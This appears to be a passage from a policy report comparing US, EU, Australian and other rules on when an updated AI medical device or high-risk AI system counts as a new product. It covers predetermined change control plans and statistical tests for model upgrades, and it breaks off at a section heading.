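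The amending regulation did not change Articles 3(23) and 43(4). It rewrote Article 43(3), which makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under device law, and added the provider's quality management system to that assessment. Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Machinery moved to Section B, so its AI requirements will come through machinery law.

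A new Article 2(13) could still change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where a Section A law already gives at least equal protection. If it limited the accuracy requirement for medical devices, a loss of accuracy would no longer affect compliance with that part of the AI Act and would instead be covered by device law.

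The European Union's amendments also clarify a grace period with its own test. If at least one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the rules start, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A maker that markets the X-ray program in Europe before August 2028 would have a reason not to change the model, since retraining that counted as a significant design change would make the whole Act apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which weakens this incentive, at least where a public hospital counts as a public authority.

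According to Schnurr, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. It appears not to have issued any as of early December.

### Australia's "kind" of device

Australia's registration rules have no close equivalent of a substantial modification. A company enters a *kind* of device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. Two devices are of the same kind if they share a sponsor (the company responsible for supply in Australia), a manufacturer, a risk class and a code from a standard list of device types. In Class III, the highest ordinary class, they must also share a unique product identifier assigned by the manufacturer.

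Because of that last condition, supporting a second operating system creates a new kind of device in Class III but not in lower classes. A maker that releases an Android version of a Class III iPhone app needs a second register entry, whereas in Class IIa one entry covers both versions.

Retraining the X-ray program's model changes none of these markers, so version 5 is the same kind of device as version 1. The device must still meet Australian safety and performance requirements, and its manufacturer must tell whoever certified its quality system about substantial changes to that system. But a bad update would be a faulty version of a registered device and would not need a new entry.

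### What the tests leave out

The tests combine a few criteria in different ways.

| Test | Intended purpose | Compliance with requirements | Risk or performance | Foreseen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) rule | Yes | No | Yes | Only through a change plan |
| MDCG 2020-3 | Yes | No | Indirectly, through listed design changes | No |
| Blue Guide | Yes | For software maintenance | Yes | Yes |
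| AI Act | Yes | Yes | Through the requirements | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes | Through the guidance | Through the guidance |
| Australian "kind" | Only if the type code or class changes | No | No | No |

Intended purpose is the easiest criterion to check because it is written down. Extending the X-ray program from adults to children clearly changes its purpose. But this criterion cannot be used to detect retraining, which leaves the purpose unchanged.

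Compliance works as a criterion only if the requirement is definite. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum for any product. If a retrained model's accuracy falls from 94% to 92% and its provider still considers 92% appropriate, one can argue under the article either that compliance is intact or that the fall has "affected" it. The article also doesn't require the effect to be negative, so an improvement could in principle count.

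Risk is closer to what patients care about, but a maker normally assesses the risk of its own product, not of everything connected to it. Schnurr describes a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's surgical risk, and system C, which monitors ward patients for deterioration, uses A's score to set its alarm thresholds. A's vendor releases a routine update, covered by a change plan, that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. The scores that reach C now mean something slightly different, so C may perform worse. A's update passes when assessed alone and C has not been updated, so neither vendor has a reason to reassess.

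Providers can make changes foreseen in the initial assessment without a new one, which favours providers that foresee a great deal. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers. A provider could describe future changes so loosely that almost anything counts as planned. It would still break the law if a planned change made the system non-compliant, but it could release that change without a new assessment. The remedy is for assessors to reject vague plans, but providers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

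All the tests also require an identifiable change. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software, can behave differently as they accumulate memory and feedback, even without a new release. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. That seems to be the right reading of the Act, since a provider that cannot trace a change cannot say whether it foresaw that change.

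Testing on live users raises a similar difficulty. Software companies often send a new version to a random share of users and compare results. Schnurr points out that this could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment could trigger a new assessment. The AI Act allows supervised testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, and the 2026 amendments extended this to medical devices and the other products in Section A. These provisions apply before a system goes on the market, and it is unclear how far they help a product already on the market.

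### The same changes under four tests

The table below applies the American, European and Australian tests to the changes from the background section and to the addition of a second operating system. It assumes that the X-ray program has no change plan, that its maker did not foresee the change in the initial assessment, and that Australia puts the program in Class IIa. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by regulators.

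| Change | US: new 510(k)? | EU device law, using MDCG 2020-3: significant change? | AI Act: substantial modification? | Australia: new kind of device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | **Unclear**: depends on the effect on performance | **Unclear**: are new weights a changed algorithm? | **Unclear**: is compliance affected? | No |
| Fine-tuning for one hospital | **Unclear**, and may differ by site | **Unclear**, as for retraining | **Unclear**, and may differ by site | No |
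| Moved alert threshold | Likely, if many more cases are missed or falsely flagged | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | No |
| New input device | Likely | **Unclear** | **Unclear**: depends on accuracy with the new images | No |
| New patient group | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Unclear**: only if the type code or class changes |
| Changed prompt or tool | **Unclear** for a prompt; likely for a tool that adds a clinical function | **Unclear** for a prompt; likely for a new diagnostic feature | **Unclear** for a prompt; likely for a tool that adds risk | No |
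| Swapped underlying model | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Second operating system | **Unclear**: depends on test results | Likely | Likely, given recital 128 | No in Class IIa; yes in Class III |

In the United States and Europe, it is unclear whether the X-ray maker's quarterly retraining creates a new product. In Australia it clearly does not, but only because the test does not consider the model. The same release could therefore send the maker back to the FDA while leaving its entry on the Australian register unchanged. An Australian official could not tell from the register that the American clearance behind the entry no longer covered the product on sale.

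### A recruitment tool, changed five ways

Schnurr's other main example raises these doubts outside medicine. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs and has passed a conformity assessment for that purpose. The retailer's HR department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which were not in the original model's training or validation data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Promotion is a separate use under Annex III, and the new data and video feature may bring new risks.

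The retailer then legally replaces the vendor as the provider of that system and has to assess the system itself. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the vendor must give the retailer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

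Schnurr then makes the change smaller in four variants and leaves each of them open.

A retailer might start using its recruitment system for every role it advertises. The system itself and the type of applicant data stay the same, and recruitment is still a single use under Annex III of the EU AI Act. But the assessment covered a competency profile for entry-level shop work, and a tool that ranks cashiers well may rank accountants badly. The change looks like a substantial modification on the wording of Article 3(23), which refers to the purpose that the provider had assessed.

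HR periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. This is the recruitment equivalent of the X-ray program's quarterly update. If the initial assessment described the retraining and set limits on such shifts, it is easy to decide whether the update counts as a new product. Without such limits, the answer depends on what "affected" means.

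**New settings.** HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. Nobody has changed any code or training data, but different people get interviews. One can argue that the vendor foresaw the change because it built the controls, but only for settings it tested.

**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Schnurr thinks the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates or the exception for continuous learning applies. The exception seems a poor fit because replacing a model is not continuous learning. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a compliance checklist for such tools and found that companies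 building on someone else's model struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance, both before and after launch. A vendor in that position may be unable to say what the new model has changed.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission's guidelines give criteria, a list of the layers at which changes happen, and examples of changes that do and do not create a new product. The layers include the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and the human arrangements around it. Changes to the human arrangements are easy to overlook, but they can increase risk even when the software stays the same. For example, if a hospital decided that radiologists no longer need to read the X-rays that the program scores as low priority, the danger of a missed case would rise sharply.

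Schnurr also recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the test, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project, and companies that update software constantly would benefit from this. The recommendation is reasonable for changes whose effects someone has measured, but "routine" only describes how often a company makes a change, so it doesn't show how the change affects applicants.

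### What makes it the same system

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that officials cannot apply the AI Act's term "substantial modification" without some idea of what makes an updated system the same system as before. On this view, the Act already relies on an answer to the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner gradually replaces every plank.

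Ferrario builds on an account by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who hold that the identity of a human-made object depends on what it is designed to do and on the norms of the setting in which people use it, so its materials can change. For AI systems, Ferrario describes the setting by a *trustworthiness profile*, the set of requirements that define proper functioning for that use, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability, and a *trustworthiness level*, which measures how well the system meets them at a given time. A system remains the same over time if its function, profile and level are the same at both dates. Two systems are the same at one moment if they match on all three.

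One of Ferrario's cases is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak hits older people hardest, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also modify the system without the provider's oversight. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but clinicians find the explanations useless and want a full reassessment. The clinicians are probably right under Ferrario's criterion. Although a comparison of accuracy alone would not have detected a new system, the new constraints and explanations alter the profile, so the old system no longer exists unless its documentation had provided for the changes.

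The other case concerns two face-recognition systems that a vendor offers to two airports. They use the same models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities regard them as the same product, but the vendor does not. For Ferrario, the answer depends on whether speed is one of the requirements that define proper functioning and, if so, whether both systems reach the same level. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for comparing two systems at one moment and largely leaves the matter to sector-specific laws.

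That gap matters for reliance because an Australian regulator needs to know both whether version 5 is still the same product as version 1 and whether the program running in Sydney is the same as the one running in Boston. In Ferrario's triage case, twelve institutions held licences. If engineers at each modified their own copy, the copies could diverge much as they do when a maker fine-tunes a program for each hospital. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report trustworthiness in a standard, auditable form. Both would help a foreign regulator whatever one thinks of the metaphysics.

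Read literally, though, the criterion is too strict for law. Almost any retraining shifts some measured score, so almost every version would be a new system, even an improved one. The level is also a single summary of many requirements, so it could stay constant while the system got better for young patients and worse for old ones. Ferrario presents the account as an aid for auditors, not as a tested compliance procedure.

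Requiring only that the levels be nearly the same is an obvious fix, but it lets small differences accumulate. Each version can be nearly the same as the one before it, even if version 9 bears little resemblance to version 1.

### Many small updates and the fixed baseline

Suppose that version 1 of the X-ray program finds 94 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and that its maker treats any loss of up to one percentage point as insignificant. Each quarterly retraining lowers the detection rate by half a point. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, every update passes. After eight updates over two years, version 9 finds 90 of every 100, and missed cases have risen by two-thirds, from six to ten.

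Purpose can drift in the same way. A maker might extend an adult program to 17-year-olds, then 15-year-olds, then 12-year-olds, and describe each step as a small clarification. Small changes of different kinds can also combine. A slightly lower sensitivity, a slightly higher alert threshold and a new brand of scanner might each be harmless alone, but together they could cause the program to miss many small collapses at one hospital.

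Comparing every new version with a fixed baseline, the version that the regulator assessed, solves this problem. In the example, version 3 has lost exactly one point against version 1 and passes, while version 4 has lost one and a half points and fails. However many updates the maker releases, the total loss can exceed the limit only through measurement error. Deciding whether a loss of half a point is real or due to the particular test images used is a separate statistical problem.

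The FDA's 2017 guidance tells makers to compare each modified device with the most recently cleared one and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance. The European texts are similar but less explicit. The Blue Guide refers to the product's *original* performance and the AI Act to the *initial* conformity assessment, but neither definition tells a provider to add up its updates. Schnurr proposes that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, and concedes that the check would add to the compliance burden. The burden looks modest for a provider that has kept its baseline version and test data, because it can run the comparison at every release.

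Retraining can make results worse for one group without changing the average, so the maker needs a baseline figure for each group that matters, such as elderly patients or images from portable machines. The maker also has to keep version 1 in working order, so that it can run the old and new versions on the same recent images. If hospitals have replaced their scanners since the clearance, version 1 might find only 91 in 100 on this year's images, and comparing version 9 with the old figure of 94 would mistake the effect of the new scanners for an effect of the update.

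Baselines can also move. When the FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the point of comparison. This is appropriate if the agency has reviewed it closely. But since each 510(k) clearance rests on equivalence to an earlier device, a product can end up very different from the original after a series of clearances.

Reliance can also leave two countries with different baselines. If the FDA clears version 6 of the X-ray program as a modified device, the American baseline becomes version 6, while the Australian entry may still rest on the clearance of version 1. The maker could then compare the same release with each baseline and get different answers about whether it is a new product. To prevent that, the relying regulator would have to record which version it accepted and learn when the reference regulator adopts a new baseline.

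## Predetermined change control plans: what they contain and what they permit

Under the American and European tests, the maker of the X-ray program cannot be sure whether its quarterly retraining creates a new product. A change plan lets the maker settle that question once, by filing the plan with version 1. If the FDA clears both, later versions that follow the plan need no further clearance.

### From a discussion paper to an international text

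The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on software that learns. A maker would describe in its first submission the changes it expected to make and how it would control them, and the agency would judge both in advance. According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the FDA accepted such plans for some time before Congress expressly authorised them.

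Congress authorized predetermined change control plans on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker does not need a new 510(k) submission or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that the section covers every type of device and took effect without further rules.

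In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA agreed on five principles for these plans. A plan should be narrow and bounded, based on an assessment of risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and designed to cover the product's whole life. The principles are not binding, but they gave the three regulators a shared vocabulary.

The FDA published the detailed American guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. Because it is guidance, a maker may depart from it and still meet the statute. The agency issued the current version in August 2025, with a flowchart and worked examples for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

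The FDA added a section on version control to the final text that was not in the 2023 draft, as Healthcare Dive noted. A maker gives its plan a title and a version number, and the FDA cites both in the letter authorising the device. A device should have only one authorised plan at a time. If the FDA still finds the plan deficient at the end of its review, it may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

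The FDA lets manufacturers choose how to number versions of their plans. At the webinar, a participant whose company had been through such a review pointed out that a plan can go through many drafts with the reviewers, so the first one in force might be called version 9. Plans and software are numbered separately, and a foreign official needs both numbers to know what the FDA authorised.

The common text is now IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90), published on 6 August 2026 after a public consultation on a draft the year before. It applies only to medical device software and repeats the five principles of 2023 almost word for word. Regulators now agree on what a change plan is, but N90 creates no requirements and leaves each country to decide which changes a plan may permit.

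### The three parts of a plan

A plan consists of a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. (N90 calls the middle part the "change plan", but here that term always means the whole document.)

In the description, the maker lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA advises makers to include only a few changes, all specific enough to test. The maker must also say whether people or software will carry out each change, how often it expects to update, and whether every customer will get the same version. If a hospital will get its own version, the maker explains which local conditions justify that.

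The FDA considers some kinds of change generally suitable for a predetermined change control plan. A maker may retrain a model to improve its measured performance on the same type of input from the same population, or extend the device to new sources of that input, such as another make of scanner. It may also add a claim about a subgroup within the approved population once it has collected enough data on that group.

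The protocol is the longest part. For each change, the maker sets out how it will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. Under data handling, the maker explains who labels the images, how they settle disagreements, and how the test images are kept from the people who train the model. The test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. Under retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a set amount of new data or a measured shift in the images.

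The maker fixes the measures and statistical tests used to evaluate a new version, and the results it must reach. The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The original serves as a fixed baseline, which stops small losses from adding up. According to IMDRF, the acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

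The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It should address changes that interfere with one another. For example, if a maker fine-tunes the X-ray program for one hospital and later sends every customer a retrained model, the new model may erase the local adjustment. IMDRF advises makers to consider this interaction carefully and warns that some countries may not allow local changes at all.

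González and colleagues point out that neither the FDA nor the EU has defined what counts as better or worse performance. They want makers to state in advance how they will weigh one measure against another, and what they will do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. For now, the maker proposes those rules and an individual review team accepts or rejects them, so one triage program's plan could be much stricter than that of another program of the same kind.

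### A short plan for the X-ray program

The figures in this plan are invented, and a real plan would be far more detailed.

| Item | The maker's commitment |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model every three months on newer X-rays. The model design, alert threshold, intended purpose and patient group (adults) stay the same, and all customers get the same version |
| Permitted data | Adult chest X-rays from at least 12 hospitals, taken in the past two years on scanners already listed as compatible. Two radiologists label each image separately and a third settles disagreements |
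| Test set | 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5,000 without, from hospitals that supply no training data. The training team has no access |
| Performance floors | Against version 1 on the same images, the detection rate may fall by less than 2 percentage points and the false-alarm rate may rise by less than 1. For patients over 75, portable machines and small collapses, the measured detection rate may fall by no more than 3 points |
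| Statistical test | For the two overall floors, the whole 95% confidence interval of the difference must lie within the limit. The maker also runs and records the comparison with the preceding version |
| Rollout | For two weeks the new version scores images at three hospitals without reordering the queue. If nothing goes wrong, all customers get it. The maker keeps the preceding version ready for reinstatement |
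| User notice | Two weeks before release, customers receive the version number, the new results for each group and any known weakness. The instructions for use change on the day of release |
| Failed test | The maker records the failure, does not release the version and looks for the cause. It may repeat the test only if the cause lies outside the retraining, such as damaged image files |

A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fits the test results reasonably well. The maker has to use one because a test on 1,000 images can make a model look slightly better or worse than it is.

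Suppose version 1 finds 940 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs and version 2 finds 938. Version 1 alone found 30 of them, and version 2 alone found 28. The measured loss is 0.2 points, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.3. Since a loss of 2 points lies outside that range, version 2 meets this floor. If it meets the others too, the maker releases it and files the results in its own quality records, without sending anything to the FDA.

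Version 3 finds 932 collapsed lungs. Version 1 found 36 that version 3 missed, and version 3 found 28 that version 1 missed. The measured loss is 0.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.8. The true loss could exceed the 2-point limit, so version 3 fails and hospitals stay on version 2. The maker may train again on better data, but the plan does not let it release version 3 just because the measured loss is small. To release it anyway, the maker would probably have to go back to the FDA. The next section discusses whether 2 points is the right limit.

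The last row of the plan follows the FDA's rule on failures. A maker must commit to recording any failure it cannot resolve and dropping the change. It may test again if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible because files do get damaged. But the maker does the analysis itself, so a company under pressure to ship could find an unrelated cause for every bad result, and an inspector might not learn of this for years.

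### What a plan cannot cover

By statute, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects changes to stay within the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker offers the device. It allows a few exceptions, such as changes that name an additional compatible device.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases closely resembles the X-ray program. A product checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to raise its detection rate and may add new makes of X-ray machine. The maker then uses the same image database to train the model to find collapsed lungs as well, with equally good results. The maker still needs a new submission, because the plan did not include that function.

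In another case, the maker of a patient monitor retrains its model to detect a patient's collapse more reliably and finds that the new version can also predict collapse. Even if the predictions are accurate, the maker cannot advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the plan's method. In the FDA's example, a maker retrains, as planned, its software for recommending ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a reference standard (the accepted correct answer for each case) that differs from the one in its protocol. That version needs a new submission. If the maker sells it without a new submission, it is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the government can seize.

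Of the changes to the X-ray program listed in the background section, retraining on newer data and adding a scanner brand are the easiest to include in a plan. A plan can also cover fine-tuning for individual hospitals, at least in the United States, if the maker sets out a separate test for each site. It could probably cover changes to the alert threshold if the maker specified the allowed range and tested both ends of it. It could not cover extending an adult program to children, because children are outside the cleared population.

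Changes to prompts and replacements of the underlying model are hard to cover in a predetermined change control plan. An FDA official said in the webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. A maker can hardly describe a replacement model that another company has not yet built, but it could specify in advance the tests that any replacement would have to pass. It is unclear whether a reviewer would accept this as specific enough. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for views on evaluating and monitoring generative AI devices. In October, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

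Plans may cover models that update themselves, and the FDA suggests that makers limit how far such a model can change. In late 2024, however, an official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Changing the plan

After two years, the X-ray maker may want to add a scanner brand that did not exist when it wrote the plan. Because a plan covers changes that would otherwise need review, the FDA treats almost any revision of it as a significant change to the device, so the maker has to file again. IMDRF takes the same view, though it notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without a new authorisation.

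The new submission includes the revised plan, ideally with the changes marked, and a summary of every update already made under the old one. The FDA focuses on what is new and does not intend to reassess whether the earlier updates were adequate, but it needs to know how the current version of the device performs.

If the FDA clears version 9 with the revised plan, version 9 presumably also becomes the "original" against which the maker tests version 10. A 1.5-point loss that the old plan allowed would then no longer count, and the maker could lose nearly 2 points more. The FDA sees the current figures at this stage, so a careful reviewer would catch the problem and could insist on the old floor. A revised plan that also compared new versions with version 1 would be safer.

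Most AI devices reach the market by comparison with an earlier device. In section 515C, Congress required a rival to compare its product with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, rather than with version 8, which the FDA has never reviewed. A modified version becomes eligible for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Legal standing by country

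The same document has different legal force in different countries.

| Jurisdiction | Source of the plan's force | What the maker does at each planned update | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 515C of the device statute | Records the update in its own quality files | In force since December 2022 |
| Canada | The device licence, with Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices | Follows the plan without a separate licence amendment | In use; guidance final since February 2025 |
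| Japan | The statute on medicines and devices (IDATEN procedure) | Notifies the authorities | In force since September 2020 |
| Great Britain | None yet | Follows the ordinary rules on changes | Reform in draft |
| European Union | The AI Act, for AI requirements only | Relies on the changes foreseen in its initial assessment | AI Act rules for devices apply from August 2028; device-law proposal pending |

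Japan legislated before the United States, creating the IDATEN procedure (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice) in a 2019 amendment. The authorities first confirm the maker's plan for improving a device. When the maker is ready to carry out a planned change, it notifies them instead of applying for a new approval. Japanese officials therefore learn of each update as it happens, while the FDA may learn of an update to a 510(k) device only at an inspection or in a later submission. The Japanese record would be more useful to a foreign regulator that wanted to know which version was current.

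Health Canada also asks for a description, a protocol and an impact assessment, but Canadian law has no equivalent of section 515C. A plan takes effect as part of the licence Health Canada grants. The practical difference for a maker is probably small, although guidance is easier to change than a statute.

Great Britain helped write the 2023 principles but had no law to put them into effect. The government announced in 2022 that it planned to allow change plans, which would be voluntary at first, as part of a wider reform of the rules for putting devices on the market. The 2026 draft regulations are part of that reform. Until Parliament approves new rules, a maker with an American plan must still ask its British approved body about any substantial change.

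Under the EU AI Act, a provider can keep changes from counting as substantial modifications by planning for them in advance. But this exception applies only to the AI Act's own requirements, and a device maker must also satisfy device law, which has no general provision for change plans. Carvalho criticises the EU for offering no objective guide to what a provider may determine in advance.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would let a maker agree a change plan with its notified body and then carry out the planned changes without seeking approval for each. This would bring Europe close to the American model, except that a notified body would approve the plan. The proposal also provides for closer cooperation with regulators outside the EU, including on reliance, but FDA authorisation alone would not make a plan valid in Europe.

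The Commission also proposed moving medical devices into Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that AI requirements would apply to them only through device law. The EU kept devices in Section A in the amendments it adopted in July 2026. The device proposal appears not to have become law, and its final form will determine whether a European maker's plan must satisfy one set of rules or two.

IMDRF warns manufacturers that differences between countries can complicate a plan meant for several of them. Each country decides which changes need a submission, and therefore what belongs in a plan, and some do not accept plans at all. A regulator that relies on foreign approvals must also decide what to do with the plans attached to them.

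### How many devices have one

Carvalho counted 53 devices with change plans in the United States up to the end of 2024, of which 15 were AI-enabled. The FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices by then, so about 1.5% of them had a plan. The other 38 devices with plans did not use AI, but they could have plans because section 515C covers all devices.

This count is weak evidence about the guidance, which the FDA finalised less than four weeks before the period ended. It also does not show how often makers used their plans. A maker can hold an authorised plan for years without updating the device, and the FDA does not regard this as a departure from the plan. Makers of 510(k) devices keep the records of planned updates themselves, so researchers can count plans in public databases but not the versions released under them.

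The 1.5% figure is close to the 2% of FDA-approved AI devices with a reported update on new data. Perhaps few makers wanted plans because few were retraining their models. It may also be that few retrained because every update might need a new submission. If the rules were the obstacle, both numbers should rise now that the guidance is final. If they stay low, the cause is probably something else, such as the cost of collecting and labelling new images.

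### Whether plans save enough work

Critics from industry complain that the route is narrow. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) objects that the FDA does not let makers set up a plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes to a company's own device, and reports that the agency's electronic form blocks the attempt. An official replied to the same complaint at the FDA webinar that reviewers would find it difficult to establish a plan this way, given the information they need. In some cases, makers may use a Special 510(k) to revise an existing plan.

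A maker whose device is already on the market without a plan must file a full new 510(k) to add one, even if the device has not changed. IMDRF expects that including a plan will make a submission slower and more expensive to prepare. It suggests that a company worried about a late launch leave the plan out at first and file it with the first change to the device.

The value of a plan depends mostly on how often the maker updates. If each quarterly retraining of the X-ray program would otherwise need a 510(k), a plan saves eight submissions in two years but requires one longer one. A company that retrains once in three years gains almost nothing, because it still pays for the planning and the review, and the scanners and patients may no longer match the plan by the time it updates.

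A predetermined change control plan can cover routine retraining, but makers can't describe in advance a new disease that alters the look of lungs on an X-ray. If one appears, a new submission may still be the quickest legal way to change the system, just when hospitals most need the update. A broader plan would help, and the FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. But each added change gives the reviewer more combinations to assess, so the FDA prefers short lists of changes.

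### Approving updates without seeing the results

The opposite criticism is that plans permit too much. In an ordinary review, the FDA sees test results for the version it clears. Under a plan, it sees a promise to test version 2, and the maker alone judges whether that version has passed.

Supporters can answer that the FDA reviewed the parts that matter most (the data, the test and the pass mark) before anyone knew the results. A maker that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can pick a measure on which the new version looks good. The maker must also produce the same evidence it would have sent to the FDA and keep it for inspectors.

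A plan may even tighten control over updates for which the need for review is now unclear. The X-ray maker currently judges for itself whether a loss in performance is significant, but the plan above would require it to run an agreed test against an agreed minimum. A plan reduces oversight only for changes that the maker would otherwise have submitted for review.

For those changes, a better pass mark cannot answer the critics' objection, because a reviewer who reads actual results may notice something that nobody thought to test. Suppose version 4 meets every floor in the plan but misses collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers. The plan has no floor for those patients, so the release is lawful and the maker may not notice the problem. A reviewer reading the results might or might not have noticed it.

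How much this matters depends on who controls the test images. The FDA asks makers to keep them away from the team that trains the model, but does not ask for an outside custodian. If an independent laboratory held the images and reported the results, the regulator would rely less on the maker's word, and hospitals could check each version against a source other than its seller. Without that, the case for plans is strongest for frequent retraining on an unchanged task, where the likely failures are known, and weakest for automatic updates, where a version may reach patients before anyone has read its test results.

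## Testing whether an updated model is still good enough

A change plan protects patients only as well as the test each new version must pass. If that test is weak, regulators abroad are no better protected than the regulator that approved the plan.

### Comparing a new version with an old one

The maker starts with a test set of cases with known correct answers that neither version was trained on. It then chooses a performance measure. For a program that raises alerts, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Many studies instead use a single number, the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

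The maker also decides how large a loss it will tolerate. Statisticians call this limit the non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials meant to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an established one. Without a margin, the maker would have to prove an improvement at every release, and two equally good versions rarely score the same on a limited set of images.

Finally, the maker sets an error rate, the chance that a version which has lost as much as the margin passes by luck. This is commonly 5%. The test's power is the chance that a version as good as the old one passes, and 80% is a typical target.

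A maker has to show that an updated model is good enough before releasing it. Finding no statistically significant loss doesn't show this, because a small or noisy test rarely finds one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model's score has really fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the test has a standard error of 0.10. A maker that releases unless the test detects a loss above the tolerance will release this model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a maker that releases only if the whole plausible range of losses lies within the tolerance.

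The gap widened in a simulation of 32 subgroups with 512 cases each, where performance in one subgroup had dropped by slightly more than the tolerance. The "no harm detected" rule approved the model in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule approved it in 2.6%. The "no harm detected" rule included the usual correction for the number of subgroups, which made harm in any one of them harder to detect.

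### How much loss to tolerate

The fictional plan lets the X-ray program's sensitivity fall by less than 2 percentage points from version 1. Version 1 misses 60 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs, so a version at the limit would miss 80, a third more. That limit seems defensible for a triage program, because a radiologist still reads the extra 20 patients' images, though later than if the program had flagged them. The same limit would be much harder to defend for software that clears images no one else looks at.

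A stricter limit requires more images. In the plan's test of version 2, the two versions disagreed on 58 of the 1,000 images with a collapsed lung, which gives a confidence interval of about 1.5 points either side of the measured difference. With that much noise, a version exactly as good as version 1 would meet the 2-point limit about three times in four. It would meet a 1-point limit only about one time in four, and the maker would need roughly 4,550 images with a collapsed lung to raise that chance to 80%.

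The plan is less strict about subgroups. For patients over 75, portable machines and small collapses, it allows a measured fall of up to 3 points and does not require a confidence interval. If 200 of the 1,000 images came from patients over 75, a version whose true fall in that group was 4 points would still pass about one time in three.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a maker can require every subgroup to pass its own non-inferiority test at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, because a harmful version has to pass the test for the group it harms. But this requirement makes good updates more likely to fail. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing in each of four independent subgroups, it has only a 41% chance of passing in all four. In experiments on public images of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had too little data to certify any update, even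 one that raised average accuracy, so they kept the old model every time.

### How small losses and lucky passes add up

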